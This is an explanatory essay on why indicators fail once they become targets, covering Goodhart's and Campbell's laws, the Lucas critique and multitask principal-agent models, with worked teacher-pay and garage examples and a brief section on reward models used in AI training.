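# Why indicators fail as targets: multitask principal-agent theory and the Lucas critique

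## Indicators, goals and the people who respond to them

An indicator is a measured quantity that people use to judge how well they are meeting a goal. School systems use test scores to judge learning, and police forces use the share of crimes solved to judge detective work. An indicator can track its goal well for years and then stop soon after somebody uses it to set pay or policy. Economists have worked out two explanations. Multitask principal-agent theory is about how people divide their effort when a reward covers only part of their work. The Lucas critique is about why statistical relationships estimated from past data can shift once a government relies on them.

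In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) took as their first example a controversy at the time over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Both sides expected teachers to respond to the money, but they disagreed about how. Supporters expected teachers to work harder and to care more about how their students did. Opponents expected them to drill the narrow skills that standardized exams measure and to drop other work, such as encouraging curiosity or improving the way students speak and write. The opponents argued that a fixed wage would be better than paying for the few parts of learning that can be measured.

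Holmström and Milgrom describe in a footnote how a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to questions on the statewide tests of basic skills in 1989, hoping to improve her own performance rating. She cheated, so her case is a slightly odd illustration of the opponents' argument, which was about teachers who would teach honestly but narrowly.

Economists call the school district the principal, the party that wants work done and sets the reward, and the teacher the agent, who does the work and chooses how. The goal is whatever the principal values, whether or not it can be measured. Here the goal is an educated child, which includes the child's curiosity and ability to write clear prose. The test score is the indicator. Incentive strength is how much the agent's reward rises per unit of the indicator. A district that adds $500 to a salary for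 every point on the class average sets a stronger, or "high-powered", incentive than one that adds $50, which is "low-powered" by comparison. A fixed salary has an incentive strength of zero.

The problem arises only when the two parties' interests conflict and the principal cannot see everything the agent does, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a popular account of the work for which Holmström shared that year's Nobel prize in economics. If teachers wanted exactly what their district wanted, the district could pay them a flat salary without supervising them.

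A regime is a stable rule for policy or reward to which people have adjusted. Fixed salaries are one regime, and pay by test score is another. All evidence on how test scores relate to learning comes from data gathered under some regime, usually one in which the scores mattered less than they will once they become targets.

### Two laws from the 1970s

Goodhart's law comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to help control inflation. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some of that was to be expected after an oil shock and a property boom and bust. But the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdown looked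 worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

Britain changed its system of monetary management in 1971. Goodhart (1984) called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his 1975 paper. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he drew the general lesson that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

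The regularities Goodhart had in mind were real. Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that a relationship can be statistically sound and still depend heavily on the institutions of the period that the data come from. Most people now know the law in a paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) quote in the first line of *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Strathern's version is catchier and also broader, because it covers any measure, whereas Goodhart was talking about a relationship between two quantities.

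The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion through his work on evaluating social programmes. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. Campbell's law, as it came to be known, holds that the more a quantitative indicator is used to make social decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second claim goes beyond Goodhart's wording because it covers damage to the activity being measured, such as schooling or policing, as well as to the indicator.

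Campbell compared voting with the census in Chicago. Voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any, yet people trusted the census figures and suspected the vote counts. He thought this was because votes had always determined who got jobs, money and power, while until recently the census had determined very little. He also described a program in Texarkana in which outside contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school, and were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators of schooling so long as teachers taught normally and aimed at general competence, but that once the scores became the goal, the tests lost that value and also distorted the teaching.

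Neither Goodhart nor Campbell derived his law from a theory. Goodhart describes his as a humorous throwaway line based on some limited observation, without the deeper analysis behind the Lucas critique. Campbell took his own evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal. Their laws therefore offer little guidance about when to heed the warning. Campbell himself noticed that some indicators, such as the American cost-of-living index, seemed fairly resistant to distortion. He wanted researchers to find out why, since his law doesn't explain it.

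The management scholar Steven Kerr published a third warning in 1975 in the essay *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, whose title sums up most of its thesis. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) agrees that the warning was a good one but finds that the essay offers little guidance on what an organization should do instead.

### What the two theories add

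Multitask theory starts from the agent's limited attention. If a district starts paying teachers for test scores, an hour spent on creative writing costs a teacher the bonus she could have earned by drilling. She then has a reason to teach less creative writing, even though nobody has cut the reward for teaching it. Holmström and Milgrom derive this from stated assumptions about what the agent finds burdensome and what the principal can measure, so they can also show when it matters. The harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the incentive should be on any other activity that competes with it for the agent's attention. In some cases the best contract is the flat wage that the opponents of test-score pay were asking for. The theory also helps explain why incentive pay is far less common than earlier single-task models implied.

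The Lucas critique, which the American economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, concerns forecasts of a policy's effects. Suppose an education ministry finds in its records that schools whose average score is ten points higher send five more students in every hundred to university. The ministry announces bonuses for higher scores and uses this ratio to forecast how many more students will go. But the ratio reflected what teachers and students chose to do when there were no bonuses. With bonuses on offer they choose differently, so the ratio changes. It may have described the old system perfectly, but the ministry was wrong to assume it would stay the same under new rules. Goodhart regards this as the core of his law, since people under a new system of control usually have a reason to adjust their behaviour to it.

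### What "corruption" can mean

Indicator corruption occurs when the link between an indicator and its goal weakens or becomes biased once people reward the indicator or use it to make decisions. The term can mean that people shift effort toward what is measured, that they falsify the figures, or that the indicator becomes less informative. Any one of these can happen without the others, but arguments about test-based pay often confuse them.

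Teachers can shift effort towards an indicator without falsifying any figures. The economist Derek Neal gave an example in Education Next in 2016. He described a testing programme that leads every school to spend three weeks each spring on test preparation that raises scores but builds few lasting skills. Suppose, with invented numbers, that students would have averaged 70 at one school and 65 at another, and that preparation adds 8 points at both. The averages become 78 and 73. Every score now overstates what students know by the same amount, so the better school still leads by five points and the correlation between scores and learning has not weakened. But the students have lost three weeks of lessons, and Neal argues that policymakers should care far more about that loss than about the correlation. The size of the loss depends on the teaching that preparation displaced, which could be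 very valuable in a school with strong professional norms and might have little value in a bad one.

If only the weaker school prepares, it scores 73 and the stronger school scores 70, so the wrong school ranks first. In this case the indicator has lost information. Kay (2012), in *The law that explains the folly of bank regulation*, reads Goodhart as saying that a measure that becomes a target loses the information that made it look relevant, because people change what they do to hit it.

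Selection alone can also make an indicator less informative, even when nobody responds to it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat an indicator as the goal plus an error, and study how well it tracks the goal among the very highest scorers. Schools in the top one percent are there partly because they are good and partly because the error raised their scores, so the score is a poorer guide to quality within that group than across all schools. How much poorer depends on the errors. If quality and error both follow a bell curve, the correlation between score and quality at the top weakens extremely slowly as the selection gets stricter. If very large errors are common enough, the correlation can turn negative, and stricter selection then picks worse schools.

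Falsification happened in Greenville, and on a much larger scale in Atlanta. According to Holmström's lecture, investigators there found cheating on the 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools, and 178 teachers and principals had corrected students' answers. Campbell took an example from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick about police departments under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. These departments benefited when burglars confessed to old unsolved cases. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more burglaries, and Skolnick believed that some of the confessions were false. Goodhart points out that authorities often want to show that their targets have worked, and may ignore manipulation so that they can claim success.

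In the formal theory, cheating is one more activity the agent can spend effort on, so the same model can cover both the Greenville teacher and the colleague who merely drills students for the test. The two problems need different remedies, because an audit can catch altered answer sheets but not three weeks of test preparation, which breaks no rule.

Real cases tend to mix shifts in effort with manipulation of the figures. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recount how hospitals responded when England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some shifted effort by cancelling scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room. Some came close to falsifying the figures by putting stretchers in hallways and counting them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours,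 but in a survey of patients, 69% said they were.

### Scores learned from data

In each of these cases somebody chose the indicator, whether a test, a clearance rate or a measure of money. In machine learning, the indicator is often itself the output of a model. Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve a score, which, as Thomas and Uminsky observe, makes the measure a target by definition. The score is easy to write down for chess, because the rules determine who won. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer to a medical question, so developers fit a score to data such as human ratings and then train the model to maximise it. A score fitted and used in this way is called a learned objective.

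A reward model is a learned objective that scores an AI model's outputs during training. Developers typically start with a base model, which is the AI model before they train it against a reward. They have it produce several answers to each of many questions and ask people which answers they prefer. They then fit the reward model to predict those preferences, including for answers no one has seen. Finally, they train the base model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. Human raters see very few of the answers scored in this last stage. Developers use a reward model because people are too slow and too expensive to rate them all.

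The goal here is good answers, and the indicator is the reward model's score. The score can differ from an answer's actual quality because the raters prefer a bad answer, for instance when they cannot check its claims, or because the reward model predicts their preferences wrongly.

A score can fit its data well and still measure the wrong thing. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer of which entries in a patient's medical record best predict a stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the strongest predictors, though none makes sense as a risk factor. The records showed only which patients had gone to a doctor, been tested and been diagnosed with a stroke, not who had actually had one, so the model was largely identifying people who use a lot of health care. A hospital that used such a score to choose patients for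 stroke prevention would tend to miss people who seldom see a doctor.

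## How rewarding one task draws effort from another

A stroke score fitted to records of who saw a doctor measures the wrong thing from the start. But even when a test measures basic skills well, paying teachers by the results can leave their pupils worse educated. Holmström and Milgrom used a small mathematical model to work out when this happens. The answer depends largely on how much extra work on one task adds to the burden of working on the other.

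### Effort, cost and pay

The agent in the model chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks. For a teacher with two tasks, t₁ could be effort on basic skills and t₂ effort on writing and curiosity. Her cost, C(t₁, t₂), is the amount of money that would compensate her for tiredness, boredom and anything else she dislikes about the effort. The principal's benefit, B(t₁, t₂), is also measured in money, but it need not be observable.

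The principal cannot see the agent's efforts. She sees a signal of each, equal to the effort plus normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance s². For example, a class's test score depends on the teaching, but also on which questions came up and how many children were ill that day. If nobody can measure a task at all, Holmström and Milgrom treat the variance of its signal as infinite.

Pay is linear, so the agent gets a fixed salary plus a₁ for each unit of the first signal and a₂ for each unit of the second. These two rates are the incentive strengths.

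Performance pay makes the agent's income uncertain because the signals are noisy. The coefficient r measures how much she dislikes this uncertainty. Under the utility function that Holmström and Milgrom assume, an uncertain income is worth its average minus a risk premium of ½r times its variance. Suppose a district pays a teacher $500 per point on the class average, and luck moves the average up or down by about 4 points a year, so s² is 16. The variance of her pay is then 500² × 16, or 4 million. If r is 0.0001 per dollar, she would give up $200 a year to avoid the uncertainty.

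The principal ends up bearing all these costs, because an agent with other options will take the job only if the pay makes up for both the effort and the risk. With one rewarded signal, the two parties therefore have this much to share:

B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½ r s² a₁²

This is their joint surplus. The salary only divides it between them, so it doesn't affect which incentive strengths are best. The best contract sets those strengths to maximize the surplus, given that the agent will choose her own efforts in response.

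### How the agent responds

Neither the salary nor the risk premium changes with the agent's efforts, so she simply maximises a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁, t₂). She adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost her exactly what it pays:

a₁ = C₁ and a₂ = C₂

Here C₁ is the marginal cost of the first task, the rate at which C rises as t₁ increases, and C₂ is the marginal cost of the second task.

How much her efforts change when the pay changes depends on how quickly these marginal costs rise. C₁₁ is the rate at which the marginal cost of the first task rises as she does more of it, and C₂₂ is the same rate for the second. C₁₂ is the rate at which more work on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes in effort. For example, an evening spent writing practice tests makes it harder to spend another marking essays. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks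 are complements, and work on one makes work on the other easier.

Differentiating the agent's two conditions shows that the responses of effort to pay are the entries of the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of C. With two tasks, a small rise in a₁ changes the efforts, per unit of extra pay, by

t₁: C₂₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

t₂: −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

The denominator is positive because Holmström and Milgrom assume that C is strictly convex, which roughly means that extra effort gets steadily more burdensome. So higher pay for the first task always raises t₁, and it lowers t₂ if the tasks are substitutes. Dividing the fall in t₂ by the rise in t₁ shows that each extra unit of t₁ displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of t₂.

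### The best pay when only one task can be measured

If the agent had only one task, and each unit of effort were worth 1 to the principal, the best incentive strength would be 1/(1 + r s² C₁₁), as Holmström shows in his Nobel lecture. This value lies between zero and one, and it is lower when the agent is more averse to risk, when the measure is noisier, and when she responds less to pay. With a perfectly accurate measure there is no risk to weigh, so she should receive the full value of her extra work. On this theory, if a test measures basic skills accurately, that is a good reason to pay teachers by its results.

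Now add the second task and suppose that nobody can measure it, so that a₂ is zero. Consider a rise in a₁ just large enough to draw out one more unit of t₁. It has four effects on the surplus:

- The principal gains B₁, the value of one more unit of the first task.
- The agent bears an extra effort cost of C₁, which equals a₁.
- The principal loses C₁₂/C₂₂ units of the second task, each worth B₂. The agent saves nothing by dropping them, because with a₂ at zero she was already doing the second task up to the point where the last unit cost her nothing.
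- The risk premium rises by r s² a₁ times the pay rise needed to draw out the extra unit. That pay rise is the inverse of the response of t₁ given above, or C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂.

At the best incentive strength these gains and losses cancel. Solving for a₁ gives the equation that Holmström and Milgrom number (7):

a₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r s² (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The numerator is the value of a unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator is the allowance for risk and has the same form as in the one-task case.

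The test's accuracy affects only the denominator. A more accurate test lowers s² and brings the denominator closer to 1, but even a perfect test cannot raise the best pay above the numerator. If B₁ is smaller than B₂C₁₂/C₂₂, the numerator is negative, and the principal would want to charge the teacher for each point her class gains on the test, even though the points are worth having and even if the test measures them perfectly.

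Negative pay, which falls as measured performance rises, is an implausible contract, and Holmström and Milgrom point out one reason it might fail. A teacher who loses money for high scores could have her class leave the last page of the test blank. If agents can always lower their measured performance without hurting themselves, negative pay achieves nothing and the best incentive strength is zero.

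### An example with numbers

Suppose that the teacher's cost is

C = ½(t₁ − 1)² + ½(t₂ − 1)² + ½(t₁ − 1)(t₂ − 1)

and that the test is free of noise. On a flat salary she does one unit of each task, because her cost is zero there and higher anywhere else. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1 and C₁₂ is ½, so the tasks are substitutes, and each extra unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of the other teaching. If the district pays a per unit of the first task, the agent's two conditions give

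t₁ = 1 + 4a/3 and t₂ = 1 − 2a/3

Let both tasks be worth 1 per unit, so that B = t₁ + t₂. The results for four levels of pay, rounded to two decimals, are:

| Pay for first task | Effort on first task | Effort on second task | Benefit | Agent's cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 0.17 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
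| 1.5 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Equation (7) gives a best pay of 1 − ½ = 0.5, which matches the table. A district that ignored the second task would set the pay at 1, the value of a unit of basic skills. Measured output would rise from 1 under a flat salary to 2.33, but the teacher would do two thirds less of her other teaching, and the surplus would be 2, the same as under the flat salary. The total benefit would rise by 0.67, but the district would have to pay the teacher that much more to compensate her for the extra effort. At a pay of 1.5, measured output would triple, but everybody would be better off with the flat salary.

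If the district could measure and reward both tasks, it would pay 1 for each. The teacher would put in 1.67 units of both, and the surplus would be 2.67. That is 0.67 more than under a flat salary, and the best contract on test scores alone achieves only a quarter of that gain.

The case for rewarding scores weakens further as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable. If that task is worth 2 per unit instead of 1, each extra unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of something twice as valuable, so the total benefit stays at 3 whatever the pay. Performance pay then only makes the teacher's job more unpleasant, and the best incentive strength is zero. If the unmeasured task is worth 3 per unit, the total benefit falls whenever the score rises, and the best incentive strength is −0.5.

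### Measuring the second task badly

Most hard-to-measure work can still be measured imperfectly. In Holmström's example, a firm can count a salesperson's sales exactly but can judge the salesperson's effect on its reputation only from customer feedback. Unhappy customers are more likely to give feedback than happy ones, and some important customers have no time to give any.

If the two tasks were independent, the firm would pay the full value of each sale but less than full value for reputation, because noise in measuring it exposes the salesperson to risk. If the tasks are substitutes, full pay for sales is too much. At full pay, the salesperson keeps selling until the value of a little more selling only just justifies the effort, so the firm loses almost nothing by cutting that pay slightly. The cut also gives the salesperson more reason to look after customers. A principal can therefore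 encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for a competing task.

The same cost function as before, with both tasks worth 1, shows how the two methods combine. The first task has a perfect measure, and the noise in the second task's measure varies. The first column gives r s², the agent's dislike of risk multiplied by that noise.

| Noise in second measure | Pay for first task | Pay for second task | Effort on first task | Effort on second task | Surplus |
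|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.67 | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 1.67 | 0.92 | 2.29 |
| No measure | 0.50 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 2.17 |

As the second measure gets worse, the best pay for the first task falls by half, even though the first task and its measure haven't changed. Effort on the first task doesn't fall in this example, because the second task also draws less effort away from it.

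In the teachers' pay dispute, improving the test of basic skills would gain nothing in the bottom row, where the test is already perfect. But adding even a fairly noisy measure of writing and curiosity would raise the surplus and justify paying teachers more for test scores.

### When the tasks are complements

Everything so far has assumed that C₁₂ is positive. Change the last term of the teacher's cost to −½(t₁ − 1)(t₂ − 1), and work on one task makes the other easier. Perhaps a teacher who has taken her class through a difficult text for the reading test finds a discussion of it easier to run. With both tasks again worth 1 and only the first measured, her efforts become

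t₁ = 1 + 4a/3 and t₂ = 1 + 2a/3

Paying for test scores now raises both kinds of teaching. A unit of basic skills is worth 1 on its own, and the best pay per unit would be 1 if the tasks were independent. Because each unit also brings half a unit of the other teaching, the best pay is 1.5. The surplus is then 3.5, compared with 2 on a flat salary and 4 if the district could reward both tasks.

For this cost function the best pay is 1 − C₁₂, which depends entirely on one of the hardest quantities in the problem to observe. Supporters and opponents of test-score pay could agree about what children should learn and how well tests measure it, and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how much harder or easier one kind of teaching makes the other.

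Holmström and Milgrom note that their general solution includes interactions between tasks in the agent's cost of effort, C, but not in the benefit, B. Basic skills and curiosity may well reinforce each other in a child's education, which is an interaction in B, but a teacher with one free hour still has to choose how to spend it.

For most of their paper, Holmström and Milgrom assume that the agent's cost of effort depends only on her total attention, not on how she divides it among tasks. This makes the tasks perfect substitutes, so an agent who works on two of them must earn the same rate on each, or she would drop the one that paid less. If one task can't be measured, it can't be rewarded, so the rate on both must be zero. Their argument for fixed wages starts from this result. The assumption reasonably describes someone with a full timetable, but it builds the diversion of effort into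 the model. The model therefore can't show that such diversion is common, which only studies of real workplaces can do.

### Work that nobody pays for

The result also depends on the agent doing some of the unmeasured task without a reward. In the example she does one unit of it on a flat salary, and performance pay could reduce that effort. Holmström and Milgrom say they do not regard all work as unpleasant. People may enjoy a job up to some limit and need incentives only to go beyond it.

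Suppose instead that the teacher dislikes every minute of both tasks, so that her cost is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂. The tasks are still substitutes, with the same C₁₂ of ½. On a flat salary she does neither task. If the district pays a for basic skills, she puts a units of effort into them and still none into the second task. The incentive displaces no other teaching, so the best pay is 1, the full value of the measured work, even if the second task is worth ten times as much. Equation (7) does not apply here, because it holds only when the agent puts some effort into both tasks.

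Earlier models with a single task usually assumed that people would do nothing without a reward, because the amount they would do for nothing makes no difference to the best contract. With several tasks, that assumption removes the main argument against strong incentives. The argument therefore applies most clearly to jobs such as teaching and nursing, in which people already do a good deal that nobody pays them for, and much less to jobs that everyone does purely for the money.

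### Why pay is linear

The results may depend on assuming a straight-line pay scheme, which looks like a choice made for convenience. Many firms pay a bonus for reaching a target, and in theory a contract that isn't a straight line can do much better. The economist James Mirrlees showed this in the 1970s for a case with one task, bell-curve noise and an agent who chooses her effort once. The principal pays a fixed wage unless output falls below some very low level, and then punishes the agent severely. With a bell curve, a disastrous result is overwhelming evidence that the agent slacked, so a hard-working agent runs almost no risk of punishment. By lowering the threshold and making the punishment harsher, the principal can get as close as she likes to the result she would achieve if she could watch the agent work.

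Nobody pays people like this, and Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. He thinks the agent in it has too few options. She picks one level of effort and never adjusts it to her results, as real salespeople do. Suppose a dealer pays $1,000 for selling 20 cars in a month. On the last day, a salesperson who has sold only 8, or who has already sold 20, gains nothing from another sale and would do better to persuade the customer to come back next week. A commission of $50 a car costs the dealer the same for 20 cars, but it makes each sale worth the same to the salesperson whenever it happens.

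Holmström and Milgrom (1987) proved a formal version of this in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*. Their agent works through many short periods and can adjust her effort in each one after seeing earlier results. They assume that neither her dislike of risk nor her cost of effort depends on what she has earned so far. The principal therefore faces the same problem in every period and offers the same reward for each success, so the agent's total pay is a salary plus a fixed amount per success. In the continuous version, the agent controls the average rate at which performance rises, random shocks move it up or down, and there may be several such measures at once. The best contract is linear in the final values of the measures.

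The 1991 model makes two unrealistic assumptions, that pay is linear and that the agent chooses effort only once, and their effects cancel exactly. It has the same solution as a richer model in which the agent acts continuously and the principal can use any pay scheme. Holmström and Milgrom think the model best fits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and they admit to using it beyond that range because it is easy to work with.

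The theorem is narrower than the story about the salesperson suggests. Hellwig and Schmidt (2001), in *Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmström-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision*, observe that much of the 1987 analysis does not depend on gaming, because the result follows from the periods being alike. They also find that, with separate periods, the theorem makes pay linear in the number of times each outcome occurs, but not necessarily in total profit. For example, two months with a profit of 1 each may earn the agent a different amount from one month with 0 and another with 2. Hellwig and Schmidt show that pay is approximately linear in profit when the periods are short, but they have to assume that the principal sees only the final total and that the agent can destroy profits unnoticed.

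Later work derives linear pay without assuming such regular periods. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) considers a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions but suspects there are others. If she judges each contract by its worst possible outcome, the best one is linear. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) proves a similar result for several tasks. Here the principal knows the average signal that each level of effort produces but nothing else about the noise. Average pay under a linear contract depends only on the average signal, so what she doesn't know about the noise can't affect it, and no other contract gives her a better guarantee.

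A principal who knows more can use that knowledge to earn more than a linear contract would give her. In a small example from *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), the principal earns 3.5 from the best contract, which pays a bonus only for the top outcome, and 3 from the best linear one. The gap is far larger in specially constructed cases with many possible actions. But the best contracts are often hard to interpret, sometimes pay the agent less for a better result, and are sensitive to small errors in the principal's beliefs.

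None of this affects the numerical example of the two kinds of teaching. The test in that example has no noise, so a contract of any shape can only determine how much effort the teacher puts into basic skills. She then chooses the amount of the other teaching that she finds least burdensome. For each level of basic skills, that amount is the same under a bonus, a quota or a commission, so the best surplus the district can reach by rewarding scores is still 2.17.

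## Indicators that reward the wrong actions

The test in the teaching example measured one task perfectly and ignored the other. Most indicators also respond to actions that don't serve the goal. A test score rises when a teacher rehearses last year's questions, and a garage's revenue rises when a mechanic replaces parts that still work. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied how much a principal should pay for an indicator that differs from the goal. He found that such pay generally doesn't lead an agent to take the best actions, even if the agent doesn't mind risk.

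### An agent who knows more than the principal

In Baker's model, the principal cannot write the goal into a contract. A school district and a teacher could never settle in court whether a child had become well educated, so the district can pay only for an indicator. The teacher also knows more than the district about where her effort would do good. She sees the situation before choosing her effort, e, at a cost of ½e².

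Let Ve be the marginal effect of effort on the goal and Pe its marginal effect on the indicator. Both vary from one situation to the next. If the district pays b per unit of the indicator, an extra unit of effort earns the teacher bPe and costs her e, so she chooses e = bPe. Her choice doesn't depend on Ve, so even if she knows where her help would do the most good, she isn't paid to act on that knowledge.

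Writing E for the average over all situations, the surplus is b·E(VePe) − ½b²·E(Pe²), which is highest at b* = E(VePe)/E(Pe²). With units chosen so that Ve and Pe each average 1, this becomes Baker's formula:

b* = (ρ × sd(Ve) × sd(Pe) + 1) / (var(Pe) + 1)

Here sd is standard deviation, var is variance, and ρ is the correlation between Ve and Pe across situations. The best rate is high when effort tends to raise the indicator most in the situations where it helps the goal most.

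Suppose a district pays a teacher for each pupil who passes a test. Half her pupils are far below the pass mark. A unit of extra help adds 1.5 to what one of them learns but only 0.5 to the indicator, because few of them will pass even with help. The other half are just below the mark, and the same help adds 0.5 to what one of them learns and 1.5 to the indicator. The teacher knows which pupils are which, but the district doesn't. The effects on learning and on the indicator each have a standard deviation of 0.5, and their correlation ρ is −1, so the best rate is 0.75/1.25, or 0.6.

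At that rate, the teacher gives each weak pupil 0.3 units of help and each borderline pupil 0.9. The district would have wanted 1.5 for each weak pupil and 0.5 for each borderline pupil. The surplus averages 0.225 per pupil, compared with a maximum of 0.625.

The teacher in this example is risk-neutral, and the formula has no term for risk. The loss arises because the district can set only one rate. Raising it increases both kinds of help in proportion, so borderline pupils always get three times as much help as weak ones, when they should get a third as much. In simpler models, a principal can avoid any loss with a risk-neutral agent by selling her the whole business, since she then keeps everything she produces, but a district can't sell a teacher the value of her pupils' education.

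*The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) mentions two examples of the same problem: a bank manager who makes more loans even though they are bad, and a hospital that runs more tests even though they don't improve anyone's health.

### The angle between indicator and goal

The weak and borderline pupils in this example are in effect two tasks, and the same arithmetic works for any set of tasks. Economists associate this version with Feltham and Xie (1994), later work by Baker, and Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*. The agent's actions are a₁ and a₂, and the rate of pay is b. The goal is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, where f lists each action's effect on the goal. The indicator is g·a, where g lists each action's effect on the indicator. The agent's cost is ½|a|² = ½(a₁² + a₂²).

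An agent who earns b per unit of the indicator chooses a = bg, so she divides her effort in the proportions set by g. The surplus is b(f·g) − ½b²|g|², and the best rate is

b* = f·g / |g|²

If the principal could choose the actions herself, she would choose a = f and the surplus would be ½|f|². With the best rate on the indicator, it is

½|f|² × cos²θ

where θ is the angle between f and g drawn as arrows. If the arrows point the same way, cos²θ is 1 and the principal loses nothing. If they are at right angles, it is 0 and the indicator is useless for setting pay. For the teacher with two kinds of pupil, f is (1.5, 0.5), g is (0.5, 1.5) and cos²θ is 0.36, which matches the 0.225 out of 0.625 above.

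The length of g affects only the best rate. For example, marking a test out of 200 instead of 100 doubles g and halves that rate. A low rate is therefore not in itself a sign of a bad indicator.

Gibbons describes how Sears, an American retailer, paid mechanics in its car-repair shops a commission based on the profits from repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into unnecessary repairs, California officials prepared to close the repair business across the state, and Sears dropped the plan in 1992. In a hypothetical garage with a similar plan, let a₁ be effort on repairs that cars need and a₂ effort on selling repairs that they don't. Only needed repairs serve the goal, so f = (1, 0). Selling needless repairs brings in more profit for the same effort, so g = (1, 2).

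| Rate | Needed repairs | Needless repairs | Indicator | Goal | Agent's cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

The best rate is 0.2, which yields 0.1 of a possible 0.5. At that rate the indicator is 1, the same as if the mechanic did one unit of needed repairs and nothing else, so the garage's owner can't use revenue to distinguish the two cases. At a rate of 1, the owner gets the full unit of needed repairs but also has to compensate the mechanic for two units of pointless work. Any rate above 0.4 is worse than no commission.

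Feltham and Xie call this kind of activity window dressing. *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007) gives another example. AT&T once rewarded its software engineers for the number of lines of code they wrote, and soon found that its programs were longer than necessary.

Needless repairs don't crowd out needed ones in this model, because doing more of one doesn't make the other harder. In equation (7), the tasks competed for the agent's effort. Here the garage loses by paying for work that achieves nothing. If that work also does harm, even a moderate amount can remove the case for commission. Suppose each unit of needless repairs drives away customers worth half a unit to the garage, so that f is (1, −½). Then f·g is zero, and so is the best rate.

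An indicator can also be distorted because it leaves something out. If both tasks matter equally and the indicator responds only to the first, f is (1, 1) and g is (1, 0). If only the first task matters and the indicator responds equally to both, f is (1, 0) and g is (1, 1). The angle is 45 degrees in both cases, so the principal gets half the possible surplus. But the best rate is 1 when the indicator omits a useful task and only ½ when it includes a useless one. Omitting a task is no reason to pay less for the task the indicator covers, unless the two tasks are substitutes.

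### Adding risk, and tasks that interact

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes an indicator by the two properties in the title. Suppose the indicator also contains noise with variance s², and the agent's aversion to risk is r, as before. The best rate becomes

b* = f·g / (|g|² + r s²)

Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the surplus is then the product of three terms:

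½|f|² × cos²θ × |g|² / (|g|² + r s²)

The second term is the loss from distortion and the third is the loss from risk. At the garage, if r s² is 5, the best rate falls to 0.1 and the surplus to 0.05. Measuring revenue more precisely could bring the surplus back to 0.1 but no higher.

This split depends on the cost function, which makes the tasks equally hard and independent. In one of Budde's examples, only the first task matters and the indicator responds equally to both, but the tasks are complements, so work on the second makes the first easier. Even an ideal agent would therefore do some of the second task, and rewarding it is less wasteful than the angle formula implies. By the formula, the principal can get half the possible surplus, but she can actually get three quarters.

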